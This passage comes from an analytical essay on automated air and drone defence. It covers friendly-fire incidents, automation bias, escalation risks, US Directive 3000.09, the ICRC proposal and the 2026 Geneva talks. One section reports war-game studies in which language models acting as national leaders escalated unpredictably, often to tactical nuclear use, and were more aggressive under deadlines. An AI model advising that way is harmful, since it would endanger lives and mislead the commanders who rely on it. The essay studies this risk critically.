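President Trump then seemed to contradict these reports, though his remark fits either account. MEAWW's *Trump reveals US Patriot missiles downed 3 American F-15 jets over Kuwait* says he confirmed on 24 March that Patriots had hit the jets. It quotes him as saying "They shot down three planes with our missiles", which does not mention Patriots, and Kuwait's F/A-18s also carry American missiles.

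No result of the investigation appears to have been made public by early December. In late September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that data compiled by the Congressional Research Service listed the losses as friendly fire, but that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. According to Air Data News, neither Central Command nor Kuwait has confirmed which aircraft or weapon was responsible. The best-supported explanation so far is that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible, but this is based on anonymous sources and images of the damage.

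There is also no evidence that AI caused the loss. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) presents the incident as a warning about AI, but says the cause could have been software, human error or both.

Whether better software would have saved the jets depends on what went wrong. If a pilot fired, a better drone classifier on the ground would have helped only if its results reached the cockpit. A shared air picture showing every allied aircraft might have helped more. The former pilot said a pilot on such a mission should first query the other aircraft's IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, identify it by eye. Software that blocked shots at any aircraft giving a friendly reply might have prevented the loss if the F-15Es had their IFF switched on, but it is unclear whether they did. With IFF off, they would have appeared in the software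 as three unidentified aircraft.

### Why a person's approval may not catch the error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured it among students using a simple flight simulator. The students watched gauges and responded to events. Some also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

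When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges showed the advice was wrong.

If air defence crews behaved the same way, and the software wrongly proposed 100 shots at friendly aircraft, operators would approve 65 of them. Crews have more training than these students, but often less evidence to check. The students had accurate gauges, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no IFF response from it and no wider air picture. Telling that crew to be more sceptical might not have been enough without better information.

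Long quiet periods make checking harder. A general who asked for help after the 2003 shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Counter-drone crews may instead have too many alerts. A crew that receives about 200 a day for harmless drones, as in the depot example, may start to dismiss them too quickly. Hawley also warns that operators who trust automation too little could be overwhelmed in a saturation attack, where he considers a high level of automation necessary.

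### People also shoot down their own aircraft

Defenders of automation can point to many cases of serious human error. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at Navy F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier, destroying one and narrowly missing another. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that Navy investigators called the incident entirely avoidable and blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment. They found that the ship's commander had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, according to Air Force Times.

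On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, after Iran had launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The pilot survived, and a full investigation is under way. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, counts at least four American fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in that war, and notes that American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994.

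These cases show that human control does not guarantee safety, but not that machines make fewer mistakes. The Gettysburg's crew also relied on electronic systems, some of which failed. A fair comparison would need the number of wrongful shots per friendly aircraft encountered, with and without automation, in similar conditions. No such figures appear to be public.

Even if software made fewer mistakes on average, its mistakes might come in clusters. Suppose human crews wrongly fire at one friendly flight in 10,000 and software at one in 50,000. Over 41,000 flights, people would make about four mistakes and software fewer than one. But every battery running the same program has the same faults, whereas crews tend to make different mistakes. If many aircraft began flying a route that matched the program's criteria for a missile, many batteries could misclassify them. Engineers could then fix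 every battery with one update, if they found the fault in time.

### Uncrewed drones and crewed aircraft

The harm from a wrongful shot depends mainly on what it hits, so an error rate that is tolerable for drones could be disastrous for crewed aircraft. Suppose an automatic system fires at one in 1,000 of the friendly objects it detects. If it detects 10,000 small friendly drones in a year, it destroys 10, which might cost $20,000 to replace at $2,000 each. If it instead detects 10,000 crewed flights, it fires at 10 aircraft with people on board.

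Governments also react differently to the loss of a drone and the loss of a crewed aircraft. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft. Trump called off a retaliatory strike after hearing that it might kill 150 people, which he wrote was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". In January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew, on alert for an American attack, mistakenly shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people on board. Iran denied responsibility for three days. Neither case led to a war, but the damage from the second was far harder to repair.

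The choice of weapon can limit the harm from an error. An interceptor drone flying at 280 km/h cannot catch an airliner at cruising speed, though it might hit a helicopter or a plane near a runway. A Patriot missile could destroy any of them. Commanders could therefore allow more automation for slow, short-range interceptors than for large missiles. This distinction weakens as interceptors get faster, and Ukraine's jet-powered Alexa Spatium can already attack helicopters.

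### How a local error could become a crisis

Suppose two hostile neighbours, A and B, guard their border with automatic counter-drone systems. One of A's scout drones strays across the border, and B's system launches two interceptors. One destroys the drone, but the other misses and flies on into A's territory. A's system classifies it as an attack drone and shoots it down. If both systems can fire only at drones over their own territory, the exchange probably ends there.

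The exchange could continue if A has also automated its return fire and its software sends a strike drone to attack the launcher in B. B's software may then detect an attack on B's territory and launch its own strikes. The dangerous step is the automatic link from defence to attack. Without it, the two defensive systems could waste interceptors on each other but would be much less able to widen the fighting.

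How far the exchange grows depends on how many further launches each launch provokes. If the average is 0.5, there will be about two launches in total, including the first. If it is 1.5, the ninth round of responses alone will contain about 38 launches (1.5⁹). At 20 seconds a round, the engagement time for the automatic system in the depot example, nine rounds take three minutes. An officer who needed five minutes to find out what had happened at the first launch would not finish until after the ninth round.

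There is no public record of two states' automated weapons setting each other off in this way. A related mistake happened within one side in 2003, when an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery he had mistaken for an enemy missile system. The Defense Science Board lists this incident with the two shootdowns. It shows how an air defence unit and an aircraft can become threats to each other by mistake, but a person decided to fire, and the incident ended there.

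Faster weapons could also leave political leaders less time to decide. Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders who face a flood of AI-generated information in a crisis may misjudge it or rely on it too heavily. An enemy might also deceive the AI. They acknowledge that AI could instead reduce miscalculation, because it may be less prone to the emotions and mental limits that distort human judgement. However, better advice would be of little use if the exchange of fire ended before leaders could read it.

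Investigations take far longer than the exchange or the crisis. The British summary on the Tornado appeared 14 months after the shootdown, and Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18. In the meantime, others can offer their own explanations. Iranian outlets claimed that Iran had shot down the F-15Es over Kuwait, which American officials denied. The uncertainty did little harm because Kuwait and the United States are allies and Kuwait quickly acknowledged the mistake, but a rival might not believe such an admission.

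Automation could make responsibility even harder to establish. If B's system destroyed one of A's crewed aircraft, B might not know at first whether the cause was a software fault, jamming, a wrong setting or an operator's decision. Detailed records could help B find out, but A would have reason to suspect B had altered them. B could still lower the risk of escalation by stopping automatic fire, admitting the error and offering compensation before it knew the full cause.

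### Language models in simulated wars

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, also tested how five large language models behave when they play national leaders. In each simulation, one model ran all eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. On each turn, it chose each country's actions from a list of 27, ranging from peaceful talks to nuclear attack. The simulations started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

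All five models escalated in some games, often in ways that were hard to predict, and a few games ended in nuclear attacks. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose about two and a half times. GPT-4-Base, which had not been through the usual safety training, was the most violent. These models are now several generations old.

Elbaum and Panter (2025) revisited this design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They substantially reduced escalation throughout the game with two changes that users could make without technical skill. This suggests the results partly reflect how people set up the models, not only a fixed tendency to escalate.

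Newer models can still be very aggressive in some settings. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of nuclear-armed states. In 95 per cent of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Full-scale nuclear attacks on cities were rare. No model chose to give in, though some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive under a deadline.

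The 95 per cent rate does not estimate what would happen in a real crisis. Payne built the games around nuclear confrontations, no real lives were at stake, and laboratories have since released newer models. The effect of deadlines may be more relevant to military use, because it suggests that a model's behaviour in a test without a deadline may be a poor guide to its advice under time pressure.

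These experiments show almost nothing about a drone-defence classifier. A classifier labels what the sensors detect. It doesn't bargain with a rival or choose between talks and an attack. To find out how often it would mistake a crewed jet for a Shahed, engineers would have to test it on sensor data from both.

The war games are more relevant to language models that advise commanders, such as the agents the Pentagon wants for planning campaigns and carrying out strikes. But the models in these experiments acted alone, whereas a commander could reject a model's advice. A more realistic test would measure how often officers under time pressure overruled a model that recommended escalation.

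## Rules on autonomous weapons and the exception for defence

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The laws of war apply to them as to any other weapon, so a commander may not use one that cannot tell civilians from soldiers. American forces also follow Directive 3000.09, which lets supervised defences against drones skip a high-level review that most other autonomous weapons must pass. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed international rules that an air defence battery could meet far more easily than an attack drone. There are good reasons for this leniency towards defensive weapons, but it depends on how crews use them, which rivals can hardly check.

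### Human judgment and senior review

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation.

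The standard does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander might satisfy it by switching on the depot's gun for one night, knowing what usually flies nearby and how the gun performed in tests. Other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for input. Testing must include an enemy who takes countermeasures.

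Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A substantial change to the algorithms or intended targets requires a new review.

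The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, along with the reasons for it and its expected duration, according to AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. But DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how strict the review is.

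### What the exemption covers

A supervised autonomous weapon needs no senior review if it engages "materiel targets" (equipment, not people) in "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". It must protect a staffed installation or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft. The depot's interceptors would qualify as long as an operator could stop them. A similar exemption covers supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles on operations. Another covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, even without supervision, and would presumably include an automatic jammer.

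Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and a design that allows for human judgment. The exemption is reasonable because a crew under sudden attack has little time to respond, an incoming drone has no one aboard, and the defenders know the area they are protecting.

However, the exemption is broader than "local defense" suggests. The launcher may be some distance from the base if a network connects them. A truck-mounted system that protects an advancing armoured column also qualifies. The directive also does not limit "materiel" to uncrewed equipment, so a supervised missile battery could apparently fire at an attacking crewed jet, which creates the same danger as in the Patriot shootdowns.

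The directive's supervision requirement is also weak. Operators must be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the directive sets no minimum time for doing so. An operator who has half a second for each jet-powered drone may have almost no chance to make good use of a working stop button.

### Pressure to revise the directive in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known. The memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also for AI that is reliable and controllable. It does not mention the exemption for defence.

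Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risk to American troops. He warned that a friendly-fire incident could cost the United States access to foreign bases, and that an enemy might trigger one by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Such manipulation is a realistic danger in air defence, because an enemy who learned which flight paths the software classifies as hostile could try to provoke a wrongful shot.

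Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, objects that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, which would make the phrase harder to remove but would not clarify it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning. The directive would then cover software that draws up target lists, which the present text largely leaves out because it deals with weapons.

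Counter-drone defence is under pressure to move faster. In a memo dated 5 November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to JIATF-401. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as writing that "self-imposed restrictions" will not delay protection against drones. Legal reviews continue under the memo, but officials must now explain any delay to a safe system, and the reported measures do not require a similar record when an official approves an unsafe system too quickly.

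### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC, which promotes and helps to develop the laws of war, published its position on autonomous weapons in May 2021. It defines them much as the Pentagon does. After a person activates the weapon, it responds to whatever matches a general "target profile", such as a certain shape, speed or heat signature, so the person does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

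The ICRC recommends two bans. One would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This might rule out a battery that kept retraining its own classifier during a war. The other would cover autonomous weapons that target people. For all the rest it proposes limits on:

- targets, for example only objects that are military by nature
- the duration, area and scale of use
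- the situations of use, for example only where no civilians are present
- human control, so that a person can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

These rules contain no general exemption for defence, but a counter-drone battery could meet most of them. A Shahed drone is a military objective by nature, but a commercial quadcopter is not, since surveyors and soldiers fly the same models. A battery that fired automatically at every quadcopter would probably break the limit on targets unless the commander had closed the area to civilian flights. A battery defending a depot beside a town might also break the limit on use near civilians, because falling debris could hit people below.

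Limits on time and area involve a trade-off, which the depot example can illustrate. Suppose friendly or civilian aircraft pass within 10 km of the depot 12 times a day, only once between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., and the software wrongly fires at one in 1,000. If it may fire by itself at all hours, it will fire wrongly about 4.4 times a year (12 × 365 / 1,000). Shrinking the zone's radius to 3 km cuts the number of aircraft that cross it to about 30 per cent of the original number, because the number of straight flight paths through a circle is proportional to its width.

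| When the system may fire by itself | Wrongful automatic shots a year | Shaheds one crew can engage in a wave |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 km, at all hours | 4.4 | 9 |
| Within 3 km, at all hours | 1.3 | 7 |
| Within 10 km, 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. only | 0.4 | 9 at night, 6 by day |
| Never | 0 | 6 |

In the second row, the operator approves five shots, taking 30 seconds for each, while the drones are farther away, and the system fires two more in the last 45 seconds. The crew loses two of nine engagements and avoids about 70 per cent of the wrongful automatic shots. The night-time limit looks better still, but an attacker who learned the hours could attack during the day. The table also leaves out mistaken shots that a person approves, which automation bias could make common.

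### One interceptor, two missions

Suppose the depot's commander allows interceptors to launch by themselves for one night. They may attack only objects that fly like a Shahed, are heading for the depot and are within 10 km, in airspace closed to other flights. After 20 launches the system must stop until the commander renews the order, and an operator watches throughout and can call it off. The directive does not require senior review for this use, which would broadly meet the ICRC's limits.

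The next day an engineer loads software that recognises trucks, and the crew sends the same interceptor to search a road 8 km away and hit any truck it finds. This use needs senior review because it is no longer local defence against an attack in progress. Under the directive, commanders also may not modify an exempt weapon for such a use without specific approval. The use would fail the ICRC's limit on targets, because trucks carry civilian goods as well as ammunition, and the requirement for supervision once jamming cut the radio link.

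| Use of the interceptor | Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Launches by itself at incoming Shaheds; an operator can stop it | Not needed | Allowed within limits |
| Does the same while the crew is in a shelter | Needed | Fails on supervision |
| Searches a road for any truck | Needed | Fails on targets |
| Hits one truck that an operator has chosen | Not needed | Outside the proposal, because a person chose the target |
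| Searches for soldiers on foot | Needed | Banned |

A weapon that searches for trucks or even soldiers would need approval from three American officials, who could grant it if the weapon passed its legal review and met the directive's other standards. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would rule out approval of a weapon that targets soldiers.

Some cases do not fit clearly into one row of the table. Just Security describes a swarm that a brigade sends against a particular formation of tanks. If the tanks scatter before it arrives, it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, since the operator chose a group that no longer exists. A defender who approves firing on 30 incoming Shaheds as a group faces the same difficulty if another object joins them, but the defender, unlike the brigade, can rely on the exemption for supervised defence.

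### The Geneva agreement of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 the United Nations set 2026 as its target for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to begin negotiating such a ban.

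More than 100 states wanted new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pressed for a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a blog's summary of a Guardian report. But the convention works by consensus, so one party can block a decision. After an all-night session, the parties agreed on 21 November "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may or may not be legally binding.

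States have agreed to draw up an agreement regulating lethal autonomous weapons within two years, according to Sputnik's *各國同意兩年內制定監管致命自主武器協議* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency. The conference's president said it would establish which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which ones states may keep but must regulate. The ICRC makes a similar distinction.

News reports' descriptions of the result ranged from a collapse to an opening towards a treaty. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in the New Indian Express, says most states favoured a binding agreement, but countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. Before the conference, Bot Mutiny had reported that both countries were seeking to block binding rules. The Guardian attributes the failure of the last session to Russian objections,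 whereas JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that the parties had set out no clear path to binding rules. The schedule at least requires governments to discuss a text, but in two years any one of them will still be able to block it. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

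### Why inspectors cannot count code

Arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors can see or measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, and inspectors used a neutron detector to tell their warheads apart. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers are studying the inner workings of neural networks to learn how they reach their results, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

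A supervised interceptor system may differ from an unsupervised one by a single setting. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. If the military dropped that requirement, satellite photographs would not reveal the change.

Suppose a state has secretly altered 10 of its 200 launchers, and inspectors examine 20 at random. If the alteration is physical, the inspectors have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one altered launcher. If it is a setting that crews can reverse in a minute, and the crews have an hour's notice of the visit, the chance is close to zero.

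Freezing the software would make inspection easier but would weaken the defence, because a battery needs new recognition software whenever the enemy introduces a new drone. The American directive requires testers to show that autonomous weapons can be reprogrammed quickly so that engineers can correct dangerous behaviour, but this ability also makes the weapons harder to inspect.

### Logs, hardware limits and confidence-building measures

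A log could record each target, what the sensors detected, and when a person approved the shot. The state could then give its rival a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code calculated from the whole file. Inspectors who later received a day's log could recalculate the code, which would be different if the log had been altered. They could also use the logs to find approvals given without real review, such as 30 in 15 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to examine each target.

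The fingerprint proves only that nobody changed the log afterwards. A state could still record false approvals from the start or leave out some launches. It would also hesitate to show a rival the logs, because they would reveal how its radar performs. A neutral body might inspect them instead, but both sides would have to trust it.

Limits on hardware are easier to inspect than limits on software. A treaty could require a physical launch key that software cannot turn, or cap the range and warhead of any interceptor allowed to fire by itself. Captured Russian V2U drones had no parts for remote control, which showed that they were autonomous. But a drone with a radio link may still choose its own targets, so finding a link does not rule out autonomy. A mechanic could also bypass the launch key, and even a short-range interceptor can hit a ground target such as a truck.

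Confidence-building measures are meant to lower risk through openness and cooperation, without limiting weapons. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control, because countries are still working out how they want to use military AI, and point to such measures as another tool. They cite a 2020 proposal that leading AI countries be more open about their military research. Two neighbours could also tell each other where their border defences fire automatically, and set up a hotline for errors. This might have stopped the exchange of interceptors between states A and B in the earlier example. But a state could lie about its settings, and disclosing them truthfully would show an attacker where its defences are slowest.

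### Whether rules would bind only those who obey

The case against binding rules starts from this weakness in verification. If a rival can cheat without being detected, a state that keeps its promise may end up with the worst outcome in the payoff table, in which it alone holds back. The White House memorandum accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the United States might feel compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

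Recent experience with landmines supports this view. For years Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states kept to the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. In 2025 they gave notice that they would leave it, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

Supporters of restraint reply that a promise to use "appropriate" judgment is not enough when lives are at stake. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls for a treaty, open reviews and tight limits on waivers, and points out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a person to approve every target whenever lethal force involves AI, with enough time and information to make a real decision. No crew could approve targets that way against 30 jet-powered drones at once. The rule would therefore need an exception for defence, unless destroying an uncrewed drone does not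 count as lethal force.

How much a rule disadvantages the state that obeys it depends on what it forbids. In the depot example, the defender lost two engagements out of nine by restricting automatic fire to the last 3 km, but the restriction benefited its own pilots whether or not the enemy followed the same rule. If a person had to choose each target for an attack drone, the drone could still guide itself after the choice, so jamming would not defeat every strike. But a drone that had lost its link could not look for new targets, while a cheating enemy's drones could. The objection to binding rules is therefore strong for attack drones and fairly weak for air defence.

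A distinction between defence and attack is worth having if states base it on what a weapon hits. An automatic system that may strike only uncrewed objects in the air, on their way to a defended place, leaves some evidence of how its owner used it. Neighbouring states can follow the tracks on their own radar, and the owner would struggle to explain a truck destroyed 50 km away as an interception. A distinction based on equipment or budgets is much weaker, as JIATF-401 showed when it bought Hornet strike drones under a counter-drone contract.

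A truck preparing to launch Shahed drones is the hardest case for the defence exception. Destroying the truck protects a depot more cheaply than shooting down the drones one by one, and a commander could reasonably call that defence. But the truck has a crew, may look like a civilian lorry and stands on enemy territory. The present American exemption does not cover such a strike, because it applies only to local defence that intercepts an attack. If the overdue revision extended the exemption to launch sites, software could choose targets on the ground under a rule written for shooting down missiles and drones.
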